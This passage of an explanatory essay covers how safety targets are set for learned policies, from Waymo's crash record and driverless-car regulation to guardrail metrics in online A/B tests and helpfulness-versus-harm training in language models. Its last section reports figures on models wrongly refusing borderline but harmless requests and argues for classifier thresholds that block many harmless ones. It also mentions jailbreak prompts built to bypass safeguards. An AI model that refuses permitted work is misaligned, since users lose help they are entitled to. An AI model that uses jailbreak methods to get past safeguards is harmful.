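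A reviewer who judged only single events would make other mistakes. Any fleet that drives millions of miles will produce some alarming videos, so the reviewer could find grounds to reject every release. The reviewer could also miss a rise from 0.67 to 0.80 injury crashes per million miles, because no individual crash would look any different.

Waymo's record supports the argument. Its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, as Stillman reports, in a period when its injury figures were far better than those of human drivers. Passing a stopped school bus does not raise the injury rate unless the car hits a child. Checking whether cars follow road rules can reveal the problem much earlier. In this case, however, the cars were already in service, so having both kinds of criterion did not prevent it.

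Deciding whether to deploy a release is harder when the two kinds of evidence conflict. Suppose a release halves injuries at junctions but illegally passes school buses slightly more often. Favarò and colleagues say that no criterion outranks the others and that none serves as a formal gate, although a single event has been enough to block a deployment in the past. They believe a holistic approach naturally resolves the dispute between judging actions by their results and judging them by principles. That approach settles what to measure, but the Safety Board must still decide whether fewer injuries justify more illegal passes, and the published criteria do not show how it would decide.

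### The record over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes crash rates for these miles alongside a benchmark for human drivers in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
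| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. There were 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86 percent fewer with cyclists. The counts include crashes that other people caused.

The human figures come from police records for the counties where Waymo operates, weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most, and they exclude freeways. Police never hear about many crashes, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark on the assumption that 32 percent go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would fall from 82 to about 74 percent.

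Waymo's safety advantage varies between cities mostly because the human injury rate varies. Waymo's injury rate was 90 percent below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65 percent below it in Los Angeles. Its own rates were similar, at 0.67 and 0.86, but the human rates were 6.71 and 2.49.

The gains are also uneven across types of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96 percent, from an expected 404 to 15, while front-to-rear injury crashes fell by 48 percent, from an expected 169 to 88. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes because they fell by less than the total, not because they became more common. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) relies on the same arithmetic to compare the mix of crashes in driverless and human driving.

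These rear-end figures do not show who hit whom. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports that, in an independent study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Most of the rear-end crashes that still involve a Waymo are therefore probably people running into it. The Waymo's cautious braking may explain some of these crashes, but so may inattention by the driver behind.

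That independent study is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers read the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

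The overall figure was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. The San Francisco reduction is much smaller than Waymo's 90 percent, but IIHS included minor crashes, where the result depends most on the researchers' judgement about what people report. The two analyses nearly agree on injuries, which are reported more reliably.

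### Which drivers, which miles, which harms

Critics have questioned Waymo's choice of benchmark more than its calculations. Infobae reports one objection, that Waymo compares new, sensor-equipped cars with a fleet that includes old ones, and so may mostly be measuring the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of vehicles and 90 percent fewer than recent models. The age of the human-driven cars evidently accounts for little of the gap.

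A second objection concerns professional drivers, whom robotaxis are most likely to replace. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, an opinion piece that favours robotaxis, discusses a report by the New York group Open Plans and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program. Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles and New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars had 2.15. For deaths and serious injuries the order was reversed, with 3 crashes in 220 million miles for Waymo and 16 in 1.75 billion for the New York fleet, or 0.014 against 0.009 per million.

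Three events are too few to distinguish those last two rates statistically. The New York rate is less than a twentieth of the 0.21 that Waymo uses for human drivers in its own cities. Better driving and slower streets are unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the two sources probably record serious injuries differently. This evidence is too weak to support the disputed headline that Waymo is more dangerous than New York's drivers.

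Deaths are rarer still. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said Waymo would need about a billion miles to show how its fatality rate compares. Waymo agrees it does not yet have enough miles to judge deaths separately.

Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) points out that traffic injuries in San Francisco did not fall between 2023 and 2025, and that robotaxis may draw people away from public transport. The city totals are weak evidence, since Waymo drives only a small share of the miles. The concern that robotaxis could add driving by replacing public transport trips is stronger. Waymo applies the wrong test when it replies that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80 percent before crashes rose.

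A Waymo mile carries about 18 percent of the injury-crash risk of a human-driven mile. If each Waymo mile replaces s miles of human driving, then

change in risk per Waymo mile = 0.18 − s

measured in human-driven miles. Injury crashes fall only if s is above 0.18. If a robotaxi trip replaces a walk or a train journey, s is zero for that trip and the risk on the road rises, however little total driving grows.

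Waymo's empty miles raise the share of its passenger travel that must replace private driving for injuries to fall. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. A hundred Waymo miles therefore provide about fifty miles of passenger travel, and at least eighteen of those, or 36 percent, must replace private driving. The necessary share is lower if the trips replace conventional ride-hailing, whose drivers also cover empty miles. Waymo may well reach that share, but its crash rate alone cannot show that it does.

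The published comparison omits some harms, including the blocked bicycle lanes, obstructed emergency vehicles and illegally passed school buses that Streetsblog USA lists. Waymo counts crashes in which someone hits one of its stopped cars, but to match police records, it excludes crashes in which nothing touched its own vehicle. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison leaves out that crash.

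### What regulators require

Britain chose its standard in public, and its law commissions put forward three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash, or safer than the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the draft principles that the Department for Transport published in June 2026 set the standard at that minimum. The Act also requires ministers to report on the fleet's performance every year, so they can't simply assume that it meets the standard.

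The standard is higher than average driving, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes compared with all drivers does not prove that it would meet the standard, but careful drivers would need to have fewer than a fifth of the average number of injury crashes to do better than Waymo.

Ten draft principles set out the behaviour the standard requires, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and working safely around emergency services. One is that cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, and the hypothetical car B would fail it. Another is that any comparison with human drivers must use British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

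The Department for Transport considered and rejected a numerical target. British trials are too small to show whether a car meets one, local crash records are unreliable in places, and crash figures become available only after a minister has to decide. These are sound reasons not to make a number the entry test, but they are weaker objections to a target for the annual report, which looks back at crashes anyway. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, techUK, the technology industry's trade body, supports the focus on behaviour. As of October 2026 the principles were still a draft, and Parliament has to approve the final version.

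The United Nations has settled on nearly the same standard. On 24 June 2026 a UN body adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which take effect in January 2027 and require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, monitor their cars in service and fit equipment that records safety data (UN News, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of an earlier draft, notes that the approach relies on a safety case rather than a single performance threshold. National authorities will therefore have to decide how good the evidence must be.

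California relies on permits. On 28 April 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that require a company to test first with a safety driver and then without one. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) puts the minimum for a car at 50,000 miles in each phase. At the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, a driver would have about 0.2 injury crashes over that distance, so the mileage by itself is very little evidence of how safe a car is.

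The decision therefore depends mostly on the safety case, which must cover 14 areas. DMV officials will evaluate it and may grant a deployment permit only if they are satisfied that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) points out that the rules never define "unreasonable risk", which gives officials wide discretion. The DMV also treats stopped cars as a safety matter, and requires companies to report cars that become immobilised, answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a request.

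The federal government does not approve driverless cars in advance. NHTSA has for years invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, most of which Covington describes as high-level narratives. The agency collects crash reports and can act against defects. It is now working towards tests of what it calls behavioural competencies, and Morrison wants the tests finished before President Trump's term ends. Stillman reports that Morrison wants a standard objective enough for a manufacturer to know with certainty whether a car passes. Neither Britain's principles nor California's permits offer that certainty. NHTSA is also proposing to drop equipment rules written for human drivers, such as the requirement for a brake pedal.

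### Who sets the driving style

None of these standards specifies how boldly a car should drive within the law. Tesla leaves part of that choice to the driver, who can pick a driving profile in its Full Self-Driving software. The software is not driverless, because a person must supervise it. In 2021 the profiles were Chill, Average and Assertive, and the last two let the car roll slowly through stop signs. Tesla removed the rolling stops in early 2022 through a recall of about 54,000 cars, after meetings with NHTSA.

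In October 2025 Tesla introduced a profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the next most aggressive profile. Reuters reported that NHTSA had asked the company for more information and stressed that the human driver remained fully responsible for obeying traffic law. That makes the driver liable, but the choice of profile also affects other people. Driving ten miles of freeway at 80 mph instead of 70 saves the driver about a minute but raises the car's energy in a crash by 31 percent, and people in the next lane share that risk without having chosen it.

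Waymo tunes its own cars. In late 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that they had become more assertive in San Francisco, and a Waymo manager told the paper that the service needed this to cope with the city's busy streets. In terms of Waymo's criteria, the company was reducing impeded progress and accepting any effect on collisions and rule-breaking.

Waymo's published data can only partly show what that was, because the company pools all its software releases and a change in one takes time to appear. But about four-fifths of the miles in the June 2026 total came after January 2025, and over that period the reduction in serious-injury crashes rose from 85 to 95 percent. A large general increase in danger would probably have shown up in these figures, though a small one could easily be hidden, especially with so few serious crashes.

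Police in California long had no practical way to ticket a car without a driver. Since July 2026 they can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond. Koopman said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a large company, but that keeping a tally of violations might be motivation enough, depending on what happens next. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations or speed, which would cost the company far more than a ticket.

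### Company targets or public ones

The best argument for letting companies set the targets is that they know more than regulators. Waymo can see how a release behaves in thousands of simulated conflicts, and it revises its methods as it learns which of them predict real crashes. A regulator who fixed numbers now might choose the wrong measures and then be slow to change them. It might count only crashes, which would reward cars that stop too readily, or only stops, which would reward cars that take too many risks. Stricter rules can also delay a car that would have prevented injuries, which is one reason the Department for Transport gives for not setting a standard above that of a careful and competent driver.

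But a company gains revenue from every additional trip, while much of the risk falls on people who never ordered a ride. The cooling policy's developers also had an interest in looser limits, but they needed the building managers' agreement. Pedestrians can't veto a robotaxi company's limits, and only the regulator represents them. Private targets also prevent comparison, because two companies could both declare that their cars pose no unreasonable risk while one allows three times as many injuries as the other.

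The argument from expertise supports letting companies propose targets but not keeping them secret, since a company could publish its targets before each release and its results afterwards without waiting for the industry to agree on common measures. Regulators could then question weak targets and would have a basis for later setting minimum ones, which Favarò and colleagues say the industry should eventually have.

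A comparison would also need mileage figures. The federal crash-reporting order does not require companies to disclose how far their cars have driven, and Waymo was the only company in the IIHS study that had volunteered the figure. The researchers counted 50 crashes that police would normally record involving cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi service, and 10 involving cars from Zoox, which Amazon owns, but they could not calculate a crash rate for either company.

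## How do online businesses weigh a breach against a gain?

A music or video app can learn the effect of most changes within a week or so, whereas a robotaxi company needs millions of miles to learn whether its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. The app runs an A/B test, which shows the new version to a random share of its users and compares them with the rest. If the change does badly, the app's owner withdraws it, having lost some money or annoyed some people.

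Online businesses can run experiments easily, but they still have to decide how to weigh the results. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, note that the reasoning behind launch decisions is seldom transparent and often differs between teams. Their employer, the music service Spotify, replaced that reasoning with a written rule.

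### A margin for harm

A *guardrail metric* is a measure that a change must not worsen by more than a set amount, the *non-inferiority margin*, however much it improves other metrics. The company launches the change only if the confidence interval for its effect on the guardrail metric excludes any worsening larger than the margin.

Suppose a video app tests a new recommendation policy and uses the share of users who complain as a guardrail. The margin is 0.05 percentage points, or 500 more users complaining per million. In the test, the complaint rate rises by 0.02 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.02 to +0.06. The upper end exceeds the margin, so the company doesn't launch the policy, even though it may be harmless or even reduce complaints. If the estimate stayed at 0.02, a test with about 80 percent more users would narrow the interval enough for the policy to pass.

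The company could instead launch every change unless the data show a significant worsening. The recommendation policy would then pass, because its interval includes zero. However, a policy tested on so few users that its interval ran from −0.20 to +0.24 would also pass, even though the true harm could be nearly five times the margin. This rule becomes easier to satisfy as the experiment gets smaller. The non-inferiority rule requires evidence that any harm is smaller than the margin, so some harmless changes fail.

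### Spotify's launch rule

Spotify's rule is to recommend launching a change if at least one success metric improves significantly, every guardrail metric stays within its margin, no metric gets significantly worse, and the experiment passes validity checks, such as whether the two groups have the expected sizes. In an example from Schultzberg and colleagues, a change is meant to increase the minutes of music people play. Podcast minutes are the guardrail, in case the extra music replaces podcasts, and the software also checks for a rise in the share of users whose app crashes.

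Because the rule also requires that nothing gets significantly worse, the margin is only an allowance for uncertainty, and a team can't use it to justify a clearly measured harm. Suppose complaints rise by 0.03 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.04. The guardrail passes because the whole interval is inside the margin of 0.05, but the rule still blocks the launch because there is clear evidence of harm. Small harms can still accumulate. A true rise of 0.01 points would often pass both tests, and twenty such launches would add 0.2 points, four times the margin for a single launch.

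A change must pass every guardrail, so each additional one makes a good change harder to launch. Suppose an experiment is large enough to give a harmless change an 80 percent chance of passing each guardrail. If the guardrails are independent, the change passes all of them only 41 percent of the time when there are four, and less than 11 percent of the time when there are ten. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by making experiments larger. For an 80 percent chance of passing four guardrails and a success metric, each test needs a 96 percent chance, which takes nearly twice as many users.

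Success metrics need a different correction because a team that tests many of them will eventually see one improve by luck. Guardrails don't need this correction. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, argues that if a guardrail passes by mistake but the gain is real, "shipping is actually correct". That argument is strange, since the change still breaches a guardrail. The earlier paper gives a better reason for not correcting guardrails. It proves that a change that truly breaches one guardrail has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that guardrail's own test, however many other guardrails there are.

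Schultzberg applied the success and guardrail conditions to 1,296 recent Spotify experiments, which contained 1,840 comparisons between a new version and an old one. The median experiment had two success metrics and four guardrails. Of the comparisons, 23.1 percent qualified for launch with the correction for multiple success metrics and 32.3 percent without it. Schultzberg cites an estimate from another testing platform that about 70 percent of tested effects are zero, so many of the rest probably failed because the change had no effect, rather than because a guardrail stopped it.

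The rule depends on margins that statistics alone cannot determine. Someone has to decide, for example, that 500 extra complaints per million users would be tolerable but 600 would not. Schultzberg and colleagues describe a division of labour in which the company requires every experiment to protect certain important metrics, while each team chooses what it hopes to improve. The company should probably set the margins too, because a team has an interest in a wide margin, which makes its change easier to launch and reduces the number of users its experiment needs.

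A guardrail is a fixed limit, so no gain can offset a breach. For this reason, some companies instead combine their metrics into a single score. Schultzberg and colleagues object that designing a good score takes long research and strong agreement within the organisation, and that one score may not suit a large and varied business.

### What an empty shelf is worth to Alibaba

Alibaba trains DeepStock, its stock-ordering policy, on a score that combines how often products are sold out with how long stock stays in storage. Cutting sold-out days by one percentage point counts about as much as cutting storage time by two days. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeepStock* why the company doesn't use the textbook formula, which assigns one cost to each missed sale and another to each unsold item. Both costs are hard to estimate, and customers who find a product sold out usually leave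 no record of what they would have bought. Alibaba can observe sold-out days and storage time, so it scores those instead.

The exchange rate between stockouts and storage time can decide which policy scores better. On historical data from early 2025, products were sold out on 2.18 percentage points more days under a rival training method than under DeepStock, but goods spent 2.81 fewer days in storage. Alibaba valued each percentage point at two days of storage, so the extra stockouts count as 4.4 days and DeepStock scores better by about a day and a half. If Alibaba had valued a point at less than 1.3 days, the rival would have scored better.

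Staff set service levels and turnover goals in the company's operating software, which converts them into reward weights. The trade-off between a breach and a gain can therefore reflect the business's priorities. According to Xie and colleagues, availability matters most for bestsellers and turnover for products that rarely sell.

Alibaba first tried the policy in July 2024 on 10 percent of its imported products. Those products' stockout rate fell by 0.83 percent and their turnover time by 9.53 days, compared with the other 90 percent. But the team had picked products with serious stock problems, and products chosen because they are doing badly tend to improve anyway.

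In April 2025 Alibaba extended the policy to all imported products and 87 percent of domestic ones. That left too few products for a comparison group, so the team simulated what the old system would have done under the same delivery conditions. Turnover time was one day shorter than in the simulation for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, and there was no distinguishable difference in stockouts. The reduction was four days for the fastest-selling domestic products and about half a day for the slowest. Alibaba estimates that it held 350 million yuan less stock, which saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs.

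The April figures are more believable than the pilot's because they cover nearly the whole catalogue, but they depend on the simulation being fair to the old system. In a third comparison, turnover time for imported products was 20 percent lower in July and August 2025 than a year earlier, though Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison does not control for other changes between the two years. By October 2025 the policy ordered stock for more than 100,000 products across about twenty warehouses.

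### A law that limits the experiment

In pricing, the law can restrict both the policy and how it is tested. When Alibaba tried learned pricing on Tmall, it could not legally show two customers different prices for the same item at the same time. The policy could still change a price from day to day, but the company could not run an ordinary A/B test, which would have required charging different customers different prices. It had to compare groups of similar products instead.

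Comparing groups of products gives weaker evidence than comparing two random groups of a million shoppers, which are almost identical. Groups of products always differ, and a price cut on one product can draw customers away from a similar product in the comparison group. The company also cannot use personalised prices, however much revenue they might earn, because the limit on them is a legal one.

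### Bidding with other people's money

Advertising platforms bid in auctions on behalf of their customers, so a bad policy wastes the customers' budgets and reduces the platform's revenue. Meta and Pinterest limit this risk by using the learned policy to adjust an existing bidding rule.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (2023), Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues at Meta used neural networks to find better settings for the existing bidding formula. They discarded the networks after training, so engineers and advertisers can still inspect the formula that places the bids.

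Training needed records of bids that differed from the usual ones, so the team added small random variations to live bids. They capped each variation at 50 percent of the bid, though most were around 5 percent. The variations lowered performance by about 0.5 percent, close to the most the company would accept over two weeks, even on a small share of traffic. The new settings then raised performance by 0.17 percent (interval 0.05 to 0.3).

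The 0.5 percent loss was temporary and affected only part of the traffic, so a lasting gain of 0.17 percent can outweigh it. If the experiment used 5 percent of traffic, a 0.17 percent gain on all traffic would make up for the loss in about two days. However, the advertisers whose campaigns supplied the data may not be the ones who benefit.

Korenkevych and colleagues acknowledge that confining the bidding policy to the old formula gives up some reward, because the best possible policy may not fit that formula. Their training method also penalises actions unlike those in the records. In a simulator, learning became unstable when the penalty was too small, and the policy barely changed when it was too large.

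*Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026) confines the learner even more tightly. Pinterest already used a PID controller, the thermostat-like device described earlier, to adjust each campaign's bids every few seconds. Once a day, the learned policy chooses how strongly that controller should react by raising, lowering or keeping each of two settings. All nine possible combinations are close to the values Pinterest had already tested.

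The policy has to balance spending the advertiser's budget against keeping clicks cheap. It gives each combination a score:

score = predicted change in budget spent − β × predicted change in cost per click

The weight β falls as the campaign nears its end, because unspent money can roll over to the next day until there are no days left. A combination that would raise spending by 2 percent and the cost of a click by 1 percent scores −1 with β at 3, but 1.5 with β at 0.5, so the policy would reject it early in a campaign and might choose it near the end.

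The team compared three ways of lowering β on recorded data from campaigns in their last week.

| How β falls | Revenue | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|
| Abruptly, one day before the end | −1.11% | −1.23% |
| In a straight line | +0.05% | −0.34% |
| Along an S-shaped curve | +1.41% | +0.49% |

They chose the straight line because it was the only option that made neither measure worse. In effect, they treated both measures as guardrails with a margin of zero, at least for the estimates, and gave up larger gains on either measure.

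In a week-long A/B test, the cost per click fell by a statistically significant 0.25 percent and revenue was flat. The paper gives neither a margin nor an uncertainty interval for revenue, so "flat" is a weaker result than passing a guardrail. Among campaigns that ended during the test, revenue rose by an estimated 0.43 percent and clicks cost 0.18 percent more, as expected from the falling weight.

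Pinterest then kept a small share of traffic on the old settings for two months. Under the learned policy, clicks remained 0.98 percent cheaper in campaigns with at least a week left and 0.72 percent cheaper in those with less time left. The team ran no significance test because the comparison group was so small. A long comparison is still useful because it can reveal slow changes that a one-week test would miss. Holding back the same users through a series of launches would also show whether small harms were adding up.

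### Constraints in a video feed

Recommendation policies can be trained with built-in limits. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes one such policy in full use on a popular short-video platform. The policy's formal objective is to maximise watch time while keeping every other type of response, such as likes, shares and comments, above a minimum.

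The team found this hard to train. Every view produces a watch time, but dozens of videos may pass without a share, so watch time dominates the training signal. They therefore trained a first policy only to encourage interactions, then trained the main policy on watch time with a penalty for departing too far from the first. This penalty replaces the minimum levels but does not guarantee that the main policy meets them.

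The live test compared three policies with the platform's existing ranking system.

| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of watch time and interactions | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Watch time, kept close to the interactions policy | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

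The constrained policy beat the weighted sum on every measure, but comments still fell by 0.619 percent. Cai and colleagues attribute this to a natural trade-off between watching and commenting. They treat a 1 percent change in interactions as statistically significant, so the fall may be due to chance. But if 1 percent is roughly half the width of the confidence interval, the true fall could be as large as 1.6 percent. In that case, a guardrail on comments with a 1 percent margin would have stopped the launch.

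A platform can also apply a constraint after training, when it ranks items. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a test on about a million users in more than 150 countries. The policy arranged 600,000 personalised playlists to maximise listening while meeting a target for the share of plays that went to a designated set of content. It raised that share by 5.44 percent, compared with 3.60 percent for fixed weights, and did not reduce total minutes played. The constraint here is the platform's own target for its content mix, so calling a recommender "constrained" does not necessarily mean that it protects users.

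According to Rawat, Horizon, the Facebook reinforcement learning platform behind the notification policy described earlier, records each business metric separately and applies the weights only when training begins. Staff can therefore raise the penalty for sending a notification and retrain on the same records. The controller keeps the volume of notifications near the old system's, which prevents the new policy from outperforming the old one simply by sending more. However, if the old system sent too many notifications, the new one will too.

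### Harms that no metric covers

That last problem is part of a wider objection that guardrails protect only what a company has chosen to measure, and only against getting worse. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so if the current feed already keeps teenagers up too late, a new policy that does so equally often passes a guardrail on that harm.

Some harms also increase the measured reward. An extra half hour of watch time may mean a pleasant evening or lost sleep, but it is counted the same way. In such cases the company would need to cap its own reward, which none of the systems described here does. Other harms take longer to appear than the test lasts. The Kuaishou team measured its policies within a single day, which was long enough to count shares but not to find out whether people later regretted the time they spent.

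A business may fail to guard against a harm that it can measure. The public dataset that Cai and colleagues used for offline tests includes a "hate" response to a video. On that data, their method reduced hate by 19 percent and increased watch time by 2 percent compared with a policy that imitated the existing recommendations. Another method cut hate by 57 percent but lost 7 percent of watch time, so choosing between the two meant trading watch time against hate. The live results cover watch time, shares, downloads and comments, but not hate.

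Protecting such a metric takes a lot of data because the events are rare. Viewers in that dataset marked about one view in 2,100 with hate and liked about one in 62. Suppose a test must rule out a 5 percent relative increase, with the usual 5 percent error rate and an 80 percent chance of passing a harmless change. If views were independent, it would need roughly 300,000 views in each group for likes and 10 million for hate. A team that wants quick experiments will be tempted to leave rare harms off the guardrail list, or to check only for a statistically significant worsening, which a harmful change can pass simply because the test has too little data.

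Guardrails are worth keeping because informal judgement would miss these harms too, and would probably miss some that the metrics catch. Anyone in the company can also read a written rule and ask why sleep or regret is not on the list. But these reasons don't justify treating a pass as permission to launch. Schultzberg and colleagues want a decision rule to specify exhaustively what the company will do with each result, which leaves no place for a concern that has no metric. Spotify calls the output a recommendation, so people can still refuse a launch that passes. Whether they do depends on whether anyone has the job of looking for harm outside the metrics, and the authority to delay a profitable change when they find it.

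## How do AI companies balance helpfulness against harm in language models?

A language model is a policy, like the one that runs a cooling plant. It observes the conversation so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Some models also act as agents through other software, for example by editing a file or sending an email. A video feed chooses among existing clips, but a language model composes its output, so nobody can list its possible outputs in advance and remove the bad ones.

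Companies train a language model first to predict text and then by reinforcement learning. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and that prediction becomes the reward. The reward represents helpfulness, while the safety constraint limits harmful output, such as instructions for making a weapon or, for an agent, an unauthorised action. A model that refused every request would stay within any such limit but would be useless.

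A released model no longer learns as it runs, so the balance set in training between being helpful and avoiding harm lasts until the next version. Companies make quicker corrections in the software around the model.

### Two scores and a switch

If raters give each answer a single overall preference, the reward combines helpfulness and safety with unknown weights. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It then trained the language model on the safety score if staff had tagged the request as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and on the helpfulness score otherwise.

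Suppose someone asks how to remove mould. Answer A is thorough but recommends a risky mixture of cleaning products, so it scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.14 for safety. Answer B is brief and safe, and scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety. Ignoring some rescaling, A's reward is its safety score, 0.14, and B's is its helpfulness score, 0.5, so training favours B. If A's safety score were 0.16, its reward would be 0.9 and training would favour A. The fusion policy's reward also changed abruptly at its threshold.

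Meta also measured how adding safety examples to training affected refusals. As Meta went from using none of its safety examples to using all of them, the model's wrong refusals of ordinary requests stayed at or below 0.05 percent. Its refusals of borderline requests, which sound dangerous but are harmless, rose from 15 to 27 percent. Tests on ordinary requests alone would have missed nearly all of that increase.

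### A multiplier for harm

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied the constrained Markov decision process to language models. It trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on judgements of harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) restates the aim of *Safe RLHF* as maximizing average reward while keeping average cost within a preset limit. The reward and cost models score only the finished answer, and every earlier token gets zero. The Lagrange multiplier λ adjusts as described earlier, here in response to a running average of the cost. The algorithm then divides the combined update by 1 + λ, so cost has half the weight when λ is 1 and 80 percent when λ is 4. This keeps the updates from growing as λ rises. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also read images, adjusts the logarithm of λ, so λ can become very small but never reaches zero.

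Over three rounds of the original method, the share of harmful answers on the team's test prompts fell from 53 to 2.5 percent, and human raters also found the answers more helpful. The team started with Alpaca-7B, a small model with little safety training, so there was room to improve safety and helpfulness at once, as with the video encoder.

The limit applies to the average answer, which is weak protection when one answer can do serious damage. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor that replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates an answer, which should let an operator change the balance without retraining.

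### Written rules and graded answers

A cost model trained on people's judgements goes out of date when the company changes its policy. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), OpenAI built the safety reward from written rules instead. For a request that the model should refuse outright, a simplified rule gives 7 points to a response that briefly apologises and says the model can't help. It deducts a point for each undesirable feature, so a refusal whose only fault is judgemental language scores 6. Any answer with disallowed content scores 1.

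The software breaks such rules into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains an apology". It then fits a weight to each statement so that the weighted totals rank answers as the rules do, and adds each answer's total to a reward trained only on helpfulness. When the policy changes, staff can edit the rules instead of collecting thousands of new judgements. The method scored 97.1 on a combined measure that falls with both unsafe answers and wrong refusals, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety judgements.

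These rules still sorted requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse, which works badly when the same request can come from a student or an attacker. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) instead trains models based on the safety of their answers. The reward penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and credits both direct and indirect help. If asked how to get into a locked phone, a model trained this way might explain how to prove ownership to the manufacturer, while an older one would refuse or give full instructions.

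OpenAI compared GPT-5, which had this training, with its earlier model o3. GPT-5 was safer on requests with both good and bad uses, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. The two models also differed in other ways, but controlled experiments gave similar results. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive.

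### Where to set the threshold

Companies also run classifiers, smaller models that read the request, the answer or both and block what looks dangerous. A classifier's output amounts to an estimate p of the chance that a request is harmful. If a missed harmful request does damage H and a wrong refusal does damage B, blocking is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (B + H)

If failing to block a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the company should block any request with more than a 1 percent chance of being harmful. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.1 percent. A more capable model can do more damage when misused, so its owner has reason to lower the threshold and block more harmless requests, even when the classifier is no less accurate.

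In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trained classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and what to block. The classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 percent. They also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260, and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. Anthropic estimated the increase in computing power from 1,000 random exchanges on its chat service.

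Anthropic moved much further towards caution in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The company reported that this happened in under 5 percent of sessions. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.38 points because it counts sessions, which can each contain many requests. A weaker answer is a smaller loss than a refusal, so the fallback lowers B in the formula, and a strict threshold reduces helpfulness less.

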